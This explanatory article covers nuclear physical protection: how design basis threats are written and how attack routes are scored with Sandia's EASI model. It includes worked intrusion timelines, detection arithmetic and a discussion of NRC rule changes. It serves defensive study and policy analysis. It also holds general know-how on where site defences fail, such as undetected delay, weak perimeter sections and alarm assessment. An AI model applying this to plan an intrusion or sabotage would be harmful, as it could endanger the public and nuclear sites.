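# Design Basis Threats and Adversary Path Analysis in Nuclear Physical Protection

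## How nuclear sites are protected against deliberate attack

Physical protection is the part of nuclear security that guards against theft of nuclear material and sabotage of the sites that hold it. It applies to power reactors, fuel plants, spent fuel stores and weapons facilities. The operator of each site runs a physical protection system, made up of the people, procedures and equipment that detect intruders, slow them down and get armed guards to them in time. No operator can prepare for every conceivable attacker, so governments specify the numbers, tools, skills and tactics of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. This specification is called the design basis threat (DBT). Analysts then look for the route into the site that would give those attackers the best chance of success, and judge the defences by how well they would stop an attack along it.

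### Theft and sabotage

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises states on protecting nuclear sites against sabotage and theft. Its 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* calls theft "unauthorized removal."

Theft and sabotage differ mainly in how much time guards have to respond. A thief has to reach the material, pick it up and get it off the site, so guards who miss him on the way in can still stop him on the way out. A saboteur only has to reach the target and wreck it, so guards have to stop him before he finishes.

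Sabotage is not always easier, though, because reactors have backup systems and a saboteur may have to disable several things. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, calls the smallest combination that would be enough a "target set". The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines it as the equipment or operator actions whose joint loss would probably damage the reactor core badly, or uncover spent fuel by draining its cooling pool. Some saboteurs may not have to come inside, and the IAEA also has designers consider stand-off attacks, which are launched from a distance.

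Whether theft or sabotage matters more depends on what a site holds. US commercial power reactors must defend against a design basis threat (DBT) of sabotage. According to the NRC, two commercial fuel plants, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, must also defend against a DBT of theft because they handle large enough amounts of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. Operators also have accounts and controls that track nuclear material and can reveal that some is missing. These help much less against sabotage by an outsider, because the saboteur doesn't remove any material.

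### One intrusion, minute by minute

In an invented example with round numbers, a lone intruder needs ten minutes to wreck a piece of safety equipment: one to get over the fence, one to cross the open ground, two to break through a building's outer door, four to break through the inner door and two to do the damage.

A sensor on the fence detects an intruder as he starts to climb and sets off an alarm in the central alarm station, where operators watch the site. An operator checks the camera picture, sees that the intruder is a person rather than an animal, and calls the guards. This takes a minute. The guards need another six minutes to get there, so they reach him seven minutes after the sensor detected him, while he is still working on the inner door.

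The IAEA defines detection as a process that starts when a sensor or a person picks up something suspicious and ends with assessment, which means finding out whether an intruder or something harmless caused the alarm. The probability of detection is therefore the probability of sensing an intruder multiplied by the probability of assessing the alarm correctly. If the fence sensor registers nine climbers in ten, and operators correctly assess eight in ten of the resulting alarms, the site detects 72 percent of climbers. The fence, the doors and the ground between them slow an intruder down while the guards respond. Analysts score separately whether the guards arrive in time and whether they then stop the intruder.

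Small changes to the site alter the result, and not always in the way a buyer of steel doors would hope.

| Defences | Minutes of work left at the first alarm | Minutes until guards arrive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the fence | 10 | 7 | 3 minutes to spare |
| First sensor on the inner door | 6 | 7 | 1 minute too late |
| First sensor on the inner door; outer door takes 20 minutes instead of 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 minute too late |
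| First sensor on the inner door; inner door takes 6 minutes instead of 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 minute to spare |
| Sensor on the fence; operator takes 5 minutes to assess the alarm | 10 | 11 | 1 minute too late |

According to the IAEA, delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection. Eighteen extra minutes at the outer door did not help because nobody knew the man was there, but two extra minutes at the inner door, after the alarm, saved the equipment. In the last row, a good sensor made no difference because the call for help went out too late.

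Defences that fail against a saboteur can be good enough against a thief, because a thief must also get the material off the site. Suppose the same man had come to steal, and needed two minutes to pick up the material and three more to carry it off the site. The second row would change: the alarm at the inner door would leave the guards nine minutes to catch him, two more than they need.

An unwatched barrier still has a little value. A patrol may come across an intruder who spends twenty minutes cutting through a door, although the patrol then provides the detection. A strong door may also deter people from trying, but deterrence is hard to measure, and the IAEA warns operators not to treat the absence of attacks as proof of it.

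Assessment is harder than the example suggests, because most alarms are not caused by intruders. Wind, rain, animals and the site's own staff also set off sensors, at rates from once a day to once a minute. Operators can reduce these nuisance alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, or by linking two different sensors so that an alarm sounds only when both react. According to the IAEA, either step can also lower the chance of detecting a real intruder. That chance also varies with the weather, the installation, the age of the equipment and the skill of the attacker, so designers cannot rely on the manufacturer's figures, and operators have to keep testing the sensors on site.

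### Why an attacker is different from a breakdown

Much of nuclear safety engineers' experience does not carry over to protection against attack, because they usually deal with equipment that fails on its own. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But an attacker who gets into the pump room can break both, and the second takes him perhaps another minute. The IAEA likewise notes that redundancy without segregation may improve safety but do nothing for security. Putting the pumps in separate, separately locked rooms helps because the attacker then needs more preparation, equipment and time. Safety engineers also separate equipment, because a fire or flood can disable everything in one room, but an attacker can deliberately seek out each room.

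A perimeter's average detection rate can hide a weak section that an informed attacker would use. If nineteen of a perimeter's twenty sections detect 95 percent of intruders and the last detects 20 percent, someone who crosses at random has a 91 percent chance of being detected, but someone who knows the site can reduce that to 20 percent by crossing at the weak section. Spending more on the other nineteen sections does not change this. Designers therefore aim for what the IAEA describes as balanced protection, in which an attacker meets comparably effective measures whichever way he tries. Keeping the weak section secret helps, but an insider can reveal it, possibly without the operator ever finding out.

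Defence in depth is the design principle that an attacker should have to get past several protective measures in sequence, ideally by a different method each time. Sites usually achieve this by placing the target in the innermost of several nested areas, each with its own barrier and controls. The methods should differ because, if the same tool opens three doors, each door adds delay but the attacker needs only that one tool to get through them all.

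The graded approach matches the strength of protection to the consequences of a successful attack, while taking account of the current threat and how attractive the target is. The consequences of theft depend on the kind of material, and those of sabotage depend on how much harm a release could do. The NRC (2026) applied this approach in a June 2026 proposed rule on spent fuel in dry casks, the massive sealed containers that hold old fuel until disposal. Because a cask store has no reactor to attack and the casks are robust, the NRC proposed letting operators of stores outside an operating reactor's protected area switch to a lighter set of rules. They would then no longer have to defend against the DBT.

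### Telling operators what to install, or whom to defeat

Regulators can write prescriptive or performance-based security rules. A prescriptive rule specifies what the operator must install or how many people it must employ. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as defeating a particular attacker, and lets the operator decide how to achieve it.

US rules for power reactors have long combined a general duty with specific prescriptions. Operators must protect against the DBT of sabotage, and they must also have at least ten armed responders, keep clear strips called isolation zones beside their barriers, and light the grounds to 0.2 foot-candle, or about two lux. The NRC's proposal would remove these three prescriptions and keep the duty to protect against the DBT. The agency argues that the fixed lighting level is no longer needed because modern surveillance technology already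 outperforms a person watching at 0.2 foot-candle.

Prescriptive rules are attractive because an inspector can check them with a light meter and a head count, and every operator knows what is required. But a site can comply with every rule and still fail to stop an attack if the required ten guards are too few or stand in the wrong place. Another site may be paying for ten guards when better walls would let it manage with six.

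A performance-based rule avoids this, but it needs a DBT to define the attacker. Without one, a rule that says "defeat the attacker" lets one operator prepare for a lone trespasser and another for a trained squad, and both can claim to comply. The rule also needs a way to score defences, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a fence whether the site would defeat an attack. Regulators and operators score defences by calculating how they would perform along possible attack routes and by staging mock attacks.

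The exact wording of the required result therefore matters a great deal, and the argument over the 2026 proposal is largely about it. Operators must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC proposes that they instead prevent any release of radioactive material that would cause radiation doses above set limits. An operator who could show that DBT attackers could not cause such a release, even if no one tried to stop them, would be exempt from most of the physical security rules for reactors.

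The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, strongly opposes the plan. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, called it a "throwback" to the complacency of earlier years. UCS argues that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that causes severe damage and a release larger than that of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC replies that existing reactors would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage, but this does not settle UCS's objection, which is about how much damage the standard would tolerate. UCS also objects that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police. Under the NRC's text, an operator would need the Commission's approval before depending entirely on outside forces.

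The security proposal, prompted by Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, was still pending in late October 2026. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported that the NRC had finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under that order, a different rule on evidence for reactor licences.

### Where the methods came from, and who sets the rules

Much of the scoring came from Sandia Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for engineering nuclear weapons, which developed methods for US regulators in the 1970s. One of these, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (*EASI*, Bennett 1977), gives the probability that guards can respond in time to interrupt a particular series of actions by an attacker. An analyst could run it on a hand-held programmable calculator. Bennett cautioned that the method is only as useful as the analyst's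 ability to identify the attack sequences that matter and find data that fit them. Sandia's teaching has since spread well beyond the United States, and the IAEA drew on the laboratory's international training course for its handbook.

The IAEA first published recommendations on physical protection in 1972 and expanded them in 1975 into INFCIRC/225, which it has revised five times since. The design basis threat (DBT) appeared only in Revision 4, in 1999, according to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016). It was included so that the operator would plan its defences against the same threat that the national authority uses when deciding whether to approve them. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, reports that member states agreed in 2024 to revise the text again, partly to deal properly with computer security and new technologies.

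These IAEA recommendations are not binding, and as Lackner notes, they let each state choose prescriptive rules, performance-based rules or a mix. Some countries have nevertheless made them binding on each other. A paper from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, cites bilateral agreements that set INFCIRC/225 as the standard for nuclear material supplied under them. A treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, also sets protection rules, which originally covered material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in May 2016 extended the treaty to domestic nuclear material and facilities, and to sabotage.

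National authorities have the power to inspect nuclear sites and punish operators, and in the United States two agencies share it. The NRC covers commercial sites. It carried out 162 security inspections in 2025 and can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down, according to its report. The Department of Energy sets the rules for its own nuclear weapons sites, including the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

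## Writing the design basis threat

A government develops its DBT in two stages. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators first compile a national threat assessment, a secret account of who might attack nuclear sites and what they could do. The regulator, or another authority the government chooses, then uses this assessment to write the DBT, a shorter description of the attackers whom operators must be able to defeat. The DBT need not match the assessment. An earlier IAEA guide, *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), stresses that a DBT is "not intended to be a statement about actual, prevailing threats". Money, politics and the limits of what a private company can do also influence the DBT, and most disputes over DBTs are about how much they should.

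### What the threat assessment records

The current procedure comes from the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). States that follow it draw on intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces, Interpol and operators' own incident reports. They also consider attacks on other critical infrastructure and adversary capabilities that seem credible even if nobody has yet demonstrated them. Analysts then decide how far to believe each report, based on whether its source is trustworthy and has the technical knowledge to be right.

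Analysts try to record at least twenty attributes for every adversary they identify. Several describe the attackers' motives, persistence and willingness to die. Others cover what the attackers have, such as people, weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles and money. Analysts also record what the attackers know, from engineering and military skills to computer security and the layout of the site, and whether they could recruit an insider, or trick or force one into helping. The IAEA accepts that data on some attributes will often be missing. It keeps attack scenarios out of the assessment because operators develop those later for their own sites.

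### From the assessment to the DBT

The IAEA divides the next stage into five tasks: screening the assessment, collating attributes, adjusting them for policy, tailoring them to particular sites, and finalizing the result. Suppose a country's assessment lists four adversaries. A smuggling gang wants nuclear material to sell, an extremist cell wants to cause a release of radiation, a protest group wants to hang a banner on a reactor building, and a hostile neighbour has commandos.

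In screening, analysts list the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences. They then ask whether each adversary has the ability to cause those consequences and, after that, whether it has the motive or intention. The protesters have neither the tools nor the wish to damage anything, so the analysts may drop them, provided they record why and reconsider if new information arrives. The IAEA urges much more caution about dropping a highly capable group just because it seems to lack a motive.

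Analysts may not drop an adversary from the DBT on the grounds that a site's existing defences would stop it. The IAEA calls this a deliberately conservative assumption, and makes it because operators could otherwise remove those defences. Suppose every reactor in the country has barriers that stop vehicles, and analysts therefore leave vehicles out of the DBT. An operator looking for savings could then remove the barriers, because nothing in the DBT would require them.

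Collating means grouping the remaining adversaries into types and describing each type. One shortcut is to take the worst value of every attribute, as in the last column here.

| Attribute | Smuggling gang | Extremist cell | Worst of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Theft | Sabotage | Both |
| Number | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Funding | High | Low | High |
| Insider support | Passive | None | Passive |
| Willing to die | No | Yes | Yes |

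No adversary in the assessment resembles the one in the last column. The IAEA wants a combination of attributes that "could realistically occur together in an adversary", so the gang and the cell should be kept separate here. An operator that prepared for six well-funded smugglers who were willing to die would spend money on defending against an attacker who doesn't exist. However, the rule relies on analysts to judge which combinations are realistic, and they can be wrong.

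In the third task, the authority takes policy into account. It may raise the assumed abilities to allow for limited intelligence, or so that defences will still be adequate as attackers improve. It may also consider public confidence and the concerns of neighbouring states. These factors usually raise the DBT, but cost can lower it. The IAEA lets authorities weigh the benefits of a nuclear site and the harm a successful attack would do against the cost of protection. They may also compare that cost with what society spends on protecting explosives, chemicals and other things that could do similar harm. For example, if a country protects its chemical plants against three attackers, the authority may reasonably question whether its reactors need protection against twelve.

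Tailoring adapts the threat description to a particular site, based on its location, how easily people can reach it, how it operates and who is active nearby. Local staff may not have the skill to do this. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013), a University of Texas study partly funded by the Pentagon, discusses the US Defense Department's decision to have its local commands do the tailoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials at the bases had no training as intelligence analysts and were reluctant to remove any threat from the national list. As a result, they may have prepared for more threats than they needed to.

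The authority in charge of the DBT invites comments from other agencies and affected parties, including operators, before making the final decision. Operators may already have told the regulator what various measures would cost. Consulting them makes sense because they know how a new wall would affect the running of a plant, but it also gives the people who will pay for the defences a say in how strong an attacker the DBT should assume.

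The finished DBT can be short. The IAEA publishes a model DBT, a table with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed. The agency supplies no values, and nearly every cell is an instruction such as "insert a number" or "insert yes or no". The table has rows for theft and sabotage, funding, tactics, planning skills, tools, explosives, willingness to kill or die, software tools, computing expertise and the ability to interfere with the supply chain. In a completed table, the number of attackers would already reflect all the adjustments, so an operator reading "5" could not tell whether the intelligence services had found five attackers credible or had found ten and the government had settled for five.

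The IAEA reserves the DBT mainly for protecting against theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. For lesser hazards, a state may write a simpler representative threat statement, which the regulator uses to draw up prescriptive rules without showing operators the threat information. States may still want a DBT for a lesser hazard if someone is known to be planning an attack, or if the data are too poor to rule one out.

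### Where the operator's duty ends

Commandos from a neighbouring state meet all the screening criteria because they are able to attack and may be willing to, but a private guard force would lose to them. The IAEA therefore has each state set a threshold of adversary capability above which the main responsibility moves from the operator to the state. The DBT describes attackers below this threshold. Those above it are beyond-design-basis threats, for which the state needs its own contingency plan, although the operator may still help to hold them off or limit the damage.

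When a government sets the threshold, it divides both the cost and the work of defence between operators and the state. Lowering the threshold saves operators money and leaves more of the work to the army or police. The country is as safe as before on paper, but in practice its safety depends on whether those forces can arrive in time, which a DBT does not cover.

In 1967, fears of Cuban attacks on nuclear plants led US regulators to excuse operators from defending against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". This exemption is easy to justify for foreign armies, but Kirkham and Kuperman think it is much harder to justify for terrorists, because government forces often do not provide the extra protection that the rule relies on. They cite testimony from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that a police tactical team would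 need 1.5 to 2 hours to respond and fully engage attackers. UCS has estimated that a trained team, once inside a power reactor site, could do enough damage within minutes to cause a core meltdown. Both groups were campaigning for stronger security, and response times vary between sites, but if UCS's estimate is right, even a police team four times as fast would arrive too late.

Aircraft are the best-known case. After September 2001 the NRC declined to include airliners in the DBT. It said that only fighter aircraft or surface-to-air missiles could stop one, and that private guards cannot have either. It also said it had required operators to prepare to limit the effects of large fires and explosions from any cause. Kirkham and Kuperman find the exclusion hard to reconcile with the NRC's requirement that designers of future reactors assess the impact of an airliner, because a threat that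 is credible for new plants is also credible for existing ones.

The inconsistency is smaller than they suggest. The NRC presented its requirement as an extra margin of safety, and thicker walls cost far less to add at the design stage than to a finished reactor. The IAEA advises states to consider designing new sites for stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, to avoid expensive upgrades later. But this explanation means that cost, and not only the threat, decided which plants had to prepare. The NRC has since moved away from the requirement even for new plants, reporting in May 2026 that it had attached conditional expiry dates to "duplicative and outdated" requirements for aircraft impact assessments.

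### The public text in the United States, and what stays secret

The US DBT for commercial sites has a public part, in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a secret part with the details. The public part describes separate threats for radiological sabotage and for the theft of special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. In Kirkham and Kuperman's summary of the version the NRC adopted in 2007, the attackers may come in several groups through several entry points. They are willing to kill and to die, know enough to pick their targets, and have a broad range of weapons and equipment, including land and water vehicles. Insiders may help them passively, by giving information, or actively, by taking part.

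This describes the type of attacker but not how many there are, how well armed they are, or how large a bomb their vehicle might carry. Engineers need those figures to design walls, and guard commanders need them to plan staffing. Keeping them secret is sensible because they would also help an attacker plan. But the secrecy means that public debate relies on leaks, congressional testimony and unclassified GAO reports, and that nobody outside can check whether a figure was based on intelligence or on the available budget.

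The NRC assumes a stronger attacker for theft than for sabotage. It reasons that theft would do more harm and that a thief needs more ability because he also has to get out. Kirkham and Kuperman agree that sabotage is easier, but they argue that this does not justify assuming a weaker attacker, since a group that can muster twelve people has no reason to send only five. They are right about this unless there is evidence that the groups interested in sabotage are smaller than those interested in theft.

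Research reactors under NRC licence do not have to defend against the DBT, even though several still used highly enriched uranium in 2013. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to regulate such reactors as little as it can. This is a fair approach to sabotage, because a small reactor can release much less radiation than a power plant, but a strange approach to theft, because a bomb-maker could use highly enriched uranium from any source.

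### How the American threats changed after September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, the NRC had operators prepare for a single team of three, with a passive insider. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the number was low because intelligence agencies believed they would detect a conspiracy of more than a few people. That belief proved wrong when nineteen hijackers in four teams carried out a plot the agencies had not detected.

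The new figure is classified. Press accounts put it at less than double the old one, or at "five or six" attackers with perhaps an insider or two. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, defended a number of this size by describing September 11 as four separate attacks by three or four terrorists each, though the nineteen hijackers averaged nearly five per team. POGO argued for at least a squad of twelve to fourteen because one organization had managed to field nineteen people at once. September 11 can't settle the question alone, because it shows how many people al-Qaeda could assemble but not how many it would have sent to one reactor.

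The weapons were more contentious. Citing a 2006 GAO review, Kirkham and Kuperman report that NRC staff proposed adding rocket-propelled grenades and 50-calibre sniper rifles to the DBT, and that the NRC removed both after hearing from the industry. The NRC also reduced the size of the vehicle bomb, which the industry had said it would not be "reasonable or practical" to defend against. POGO called this a debate over how much the industry should have to pay. The Nuclear Energy Institute answered that reactor containments already withstand rocket-propelled grenades. Kirkham and Kuperman reply that if plants could already cope, the NRC would have had no reason to drop the weapon when the industry complained. Their inference is plausible but not conclusive, because even a plant that could cope might have had to pay to prove it.

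Whether cost influenced the NRC's decision is also a legal question. The IAEA allows a state to trim its DBT because of cost, and a state that does so openly is following the procedure. American law is stricter. Kirkham and Kuperman note that the NRC is not supposed to consider economic costs when it ensures adequate protection of public health and safety. If the NRC took those weapons off the list because of cost, it did something that Congress had not permitted, even though the IAEA would allow it.

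The Energy Department, which protects nuclear weapons and weapons material, issued a tougher DBT in 2003. POGO told Congress in 2006 that the department was assuming an attacking force three times the size of the one the NRC assumed, with the weapons that the NRC had rejected. Guards had to keep attackers from reaching nuclear weapons, or weapons material in transit. At fixed sites holding the material, they had to deny attackers enough time to finish their task. After four revisions in five years, the department replaced the DBT in November 2008 with a Graded Security Protection policy. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, citing a 2010 GAO report, this was the same kind of document with a smaller and less capable attacker. At the time of their study, sites were still working to the 2003 version while they planned for the new one. Y-12 was one of six sites in the weapons complex that had to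 guard weapons material against theft.

POGO attributed the change to several sites that could not meet the 2003 threat and did not want to pay to meet it. The group also objected that the new policy set a "floating bar", which let the department apply different standards to sites with the same kind of material.

The two commercial fuel plants in Virginia and Tennessee handled about two tons of highly enriched uranium a year for naval reactors under the NRC's DBT, while the Energy Department protected equivalent material under its own. These different standards are hard to justify. In 2007 GAO recommended that the agencies develop a common DBT for all sites that store or process this most sensitive category of material.

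### The dispute over the method

Another criticism of the DBT, separate from industry pressure, concerns affordability. Sergiy Kondratov and Friedrich Steinhäusler, two specialists whom Kirkham and Kuperman discuss, argue that it distorts the method wherever countries use it. Most countries cannot afford defences against an attack on the scale of September 11, so officials define the threat as a weaker attacker. The two would rather admit this openly, with three tiers: defence against the strongest credible non-state attacker, defence up to the most the country can afford, and an international minimum. Kirkham and Kuperman object that attackers could use such a scheme to choose which countries to target. That is a real drawback, although attackers can probably guess that poor countries have weaker defences.

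Another objection is that the DBT is fixed while attackers adapt. If every reactor in a country prepares for five men coming by land, a clever group will send six, come by boat, or choose another target. Critics led by the nuclear engineer Edward Blandford proposed using game theory, in which the defender assumes that the attacker will choose the target with the highest expected gain. The attacker's expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the harm done and by the value he puts on that harm.

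Suppose an attacker values all harm equally. To use invented numbers, an attack on a reactor has a 10 percent chance of success and would do 100 units of harm, while an attack on a chemical store has a 60 percent chance and would do 30 units. The expected harm is 10 units at the reactor and 18 at the store, so the next dollar of protection should go to the store. An authority working only from a reactor DBT would miss this, because that DBT doesn't cover the chemical store.

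Kirkham and Kuperman doubt that this would work better in practice. Nobody knows what value a terrorist group puts on a given kind of harm. The simple models also assume that attackers know the defences, but often they do not. Al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant in its 2001 plot but dropped the idea because it wrongly believed that the airspace around such plants was restricted. The approach would also require somebody to control the security budgets of many agencies at once, which would be hard to administer.

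The complaint about likelihood has a parallel in reactor safety. The NRC modelled the DBT of the 1970s on the design basis accident, a severe accident that a plant must be built to survive. Safety engineers learned that concentrating on one severe accident led them to neglect lesser but much more likely failures, so they moved to probabilistic methods, which weight each accident by its expected frequency. Security analysts have mostly not made this change, and a DBT attack gets the same weight whether officials expect one every decade or one every ten thousand years.

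The critics have identified a real gap, but it is not clear what would fill it. Engineers have statistics on pump failures, but estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism vary enormously. Kirkham and Kuperman quote one scholar who put the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon at far below one in a million, and another who in 2008 gave even odds of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within ten years. The two estimates are not for quite the same event, but an engineer who weighted attacks by such figures could justify almost any budget.

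Defenders of the DBT reply that nobody can finish or judge a design without a stated attacker, since a capable enough attacker can get through any wall. According to the IAEA, a DBT provides a baseline for evaluating a system and a clear basis for defining the operator's responsibilities. It also lets a regulator run mock attacks with a known standard for passing. The NRC has long held that zero risk is impossible. In 2016 its commissioners decided that "high assurance" in its security rules meant the same as "reasonable assurance" in its safety rules, and that the agency should not regulate security with a "zero risk" mentality. The NRC now proposes to use "reasonable assurance" throughout.

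This is a good argument for having a limit, but it doesn't help decide where to set it, which is mostly what critics of the American DBTs complain about. Kirkham and Kuperman keep the method. They would set one DBT for every US site, public or private, where an attack could be catastrophic, then split it into a part that the operator must defeat and a part that government forces must defeat. The split is the more useful half of the proposal, because a government that had to write down its own share of the threat could no longer assume that someone else would handle it. The single standard would give up some of the graded approach, and they defend it by saying that nobody can reliably rank the consequences of different attacks. That seems too strong, because a country can be unsure how theft and sabotage compare and still have good reason to treat two sites differently.

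### What the 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's security proposal of June 2026 would make the DBT of sabotage more important, because it would offer an exemption from most physical security rules to sites where the DBT attackers could not cause a large release even if unopposed. The NRC would have operators check this by looking for "achievable target sets", which are groups of equipment that those attackers could disable and whose loss would lead to radiation doses above the limits too quickly for anyone to prevent them.

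A small change in the DBT could therefore have large effects. Suppose that disabling the smallest target set at a new reactor would take six people. The owner might need no armed guards if the DBT had five attackers, but the full rules would apply if it had six. Under the existing rules, the sixth attacker would mean a somewhat larger guard force. The proposal makes it even more important to base the number of attackers on evidence about real attackers, and the public cannot check whether this is done.

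The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. UCS calls saving owners money the rule's "clear objective". The chairman of the NRC, Ho K. Nieh, defended the rule, saying the old regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The proposal is stricter on theft, which UCS welcomes. Owners would have to tighten security for high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel that many experimental small reactors need, because it is more useful to a bomb-maker than regulators had assumed.

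Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reported in February that the NRC had also dropped three unfinished security rules for spent fuel and a waste repository, citing a change in priorities under the president's executive order. The NRC had proposed one of them in December 2007.

### Keeping the threat current

Because threats change, the IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the DBT about every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an attack anywhere changes the understanding of the threat, the law changes, or a site's holdings change. A review need not lead to a revision. For urgent threats, the agency advises states to set up alert levels in advance, each with a list of extra measures that operators put in place when the government raises the level. This keeps the DBT stable enough for operators to build to, which matters because physical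 barriers can take years to build, even though adversaries can change tactics within weeks.

Artificial intelligence is a recent test of the arrangement. In the second half of 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organization, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, convened developers and nuclear security experts to discuss how advanced AI models could help someone commit theft or sabotage. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that participants expected most of the help to come before the attack, in choosing a target and planning. A lot of information about civilian nuclear sites is public but scattered through documents too long and technical for most people to use, and a model can process them all. Models could also help with cyber-attacks and with deceiving staff. At the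 best-protected sites, someone would probably still have to enter in person.

Some of the experts doubted that this was new, because software could already sift large amounts of data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) likewise presents AI as something that could accelerate existing threats rather than create new ones. Both judgements concern the models of 2025, so an assessment based on them is already due for review under the IAEA's timetable.

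An attacker with such help would score higher on the model form in the rows for planning skills, knowledge of the site and computing expertise. The scores for numbers, weapons and willingness to die would stay the same. This change matters most for the rule about credible combinations. Analysts could once assume that a small, poor group would also be ignorant, and they will have screened out some groups for that reason, so those exclusions need to be reviewed.

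The American DBT already assumes attackers who know how to pick their targets and may have an insider, so better information adds less to them than it would to an amateur. AI may change how many real groups come close to that description. This would affect the likelihood of an attack, but the form has no row for likelihood. An authority could therefore correctly conclude that its DBT needed no revision, even though an attack had become more probable.

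Lackner and Kara want AI developers to keep their models from reconstructing sensitive information about sites, but they expect the nuclear side to do most of the work, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, and this conclusion suits its members, but the point about open models is still correct. The Forum adds that developers struggle even to test for the danger, because the facts that would make an answer harmful are often secret.

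Nuclear operators and regulators could respond by publishing less. The Frontier Model Forum observes that openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. But residents near a plant and critics such as UCS rely on the same documents to judge whether it is safe, and they already lack access to the DBT's figures.

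## Scoring one route with the EASI model

Once an operator knows which attackers to prepare for, an analyst can use Sandia's EASI method to evaluate the site's defenses against them, one route at a time. The method estimates the probability of interruption, P(I), which is the chance that the response force arrives before the attacker finishes.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, present the mathematics and programs for both calculators. The improved programs store the inputs, so an analyst can change one number and rerun the calculation without retyping the rest. The method is still best for comparing one change with another, because the scores depend on inputs that analysts often know only roughly.

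### The inputs and where they come from

The analyst divides the route into tasks, such as getting through a fence or forcing a door. Each task has a mean time and a standard deviation, which measures how far the time typically strays from the mean. A task may also have a sensor at its start, with a probability of detection, P(D). The other inputs are the mean and standard deviation of the response time and the probability of communication, P(C), which is the chance that a detection leads to a correct call to the response force.

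P(D) should come from tests on site. Testers repeatedly cross the area that a sensor covers and count the misses, and the number of trials limits the P(D) that the operator can claim. A sensor that detects nine intruders in ten has just under a 5 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a miss, so 29 straight detections support a P(D) of at least 0.9 with 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, six straight detections support only 0.61, and a claim of 0.97 requires 99. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tables for Trials and Failures with PD for Designated Confidence Level* (2014) gives the figures for tests with some misses.

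If two sensors cover the same door, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of missing an intruder. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia National Laboratories training exercise, one sensor on a door misses half of all intruders and another misses one in ten. If the sensors fail independently, both miss 5 percent of intruders, so P(D) is 0.95.

Task times come from published values, performance tests and expert estimates, according to training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Response time is easier to measure because a site can time its own drills. In the Oak Ridge example, an operator assesses the alarm and tells the head of shift, who sends a team. The team puts on vests and helmets, picks up weapons, leaves its building and moves 135 metres to the target.

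Analysts usually give P(C) a conventional value. Bennett and Sasser use 0.9 and the Sandia exercise uses 0.97. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023) start from 0.95, which they attribute to Sandia's evaluations. Analysts also differ over where to count the operator's judgement of the alarm. In *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) include it in P(D), whereas the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) includes it in P(C). Either works, but an analyst who takes P(D) from one source and P(C) from another can easily leave out the operator's judgement and overrate the site.

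The inputs for each task must also describe the same attacker using the same method. Rivera and colleagues point out that a slow way through a wall may be quieter than a fast one. An analyst who enters the slow method's time with the fast method's P(D) is scoring a slow, noisy attack, which nobody would make and which is unusually easy to stop.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bennett and Sasser use "alarm" to mean that the response force has actually been told. An alarm therefore needs both detection and communication:

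P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

The force must then arrive before the attacker finishes. It interrupts him if *t*ₐ − *t*ᵣ > 0, where *t*ₐ is the time he still needs when the sensor reacts and *t*ᵣ is the time the force needs to respond.

Bennett and Sasser assume that the response time and the time for each task vary independently and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The time remaining minus the response time is then also normally distributed. Its mean, μ, is the average time remaining minus the average response time. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation σ, is the sum of the variances of the response time and of every remaining task. The chance that the response force arrives in time, P(R|A), is the probability that this difference is greater than zero, and it depends only on the ratio μ/σ.

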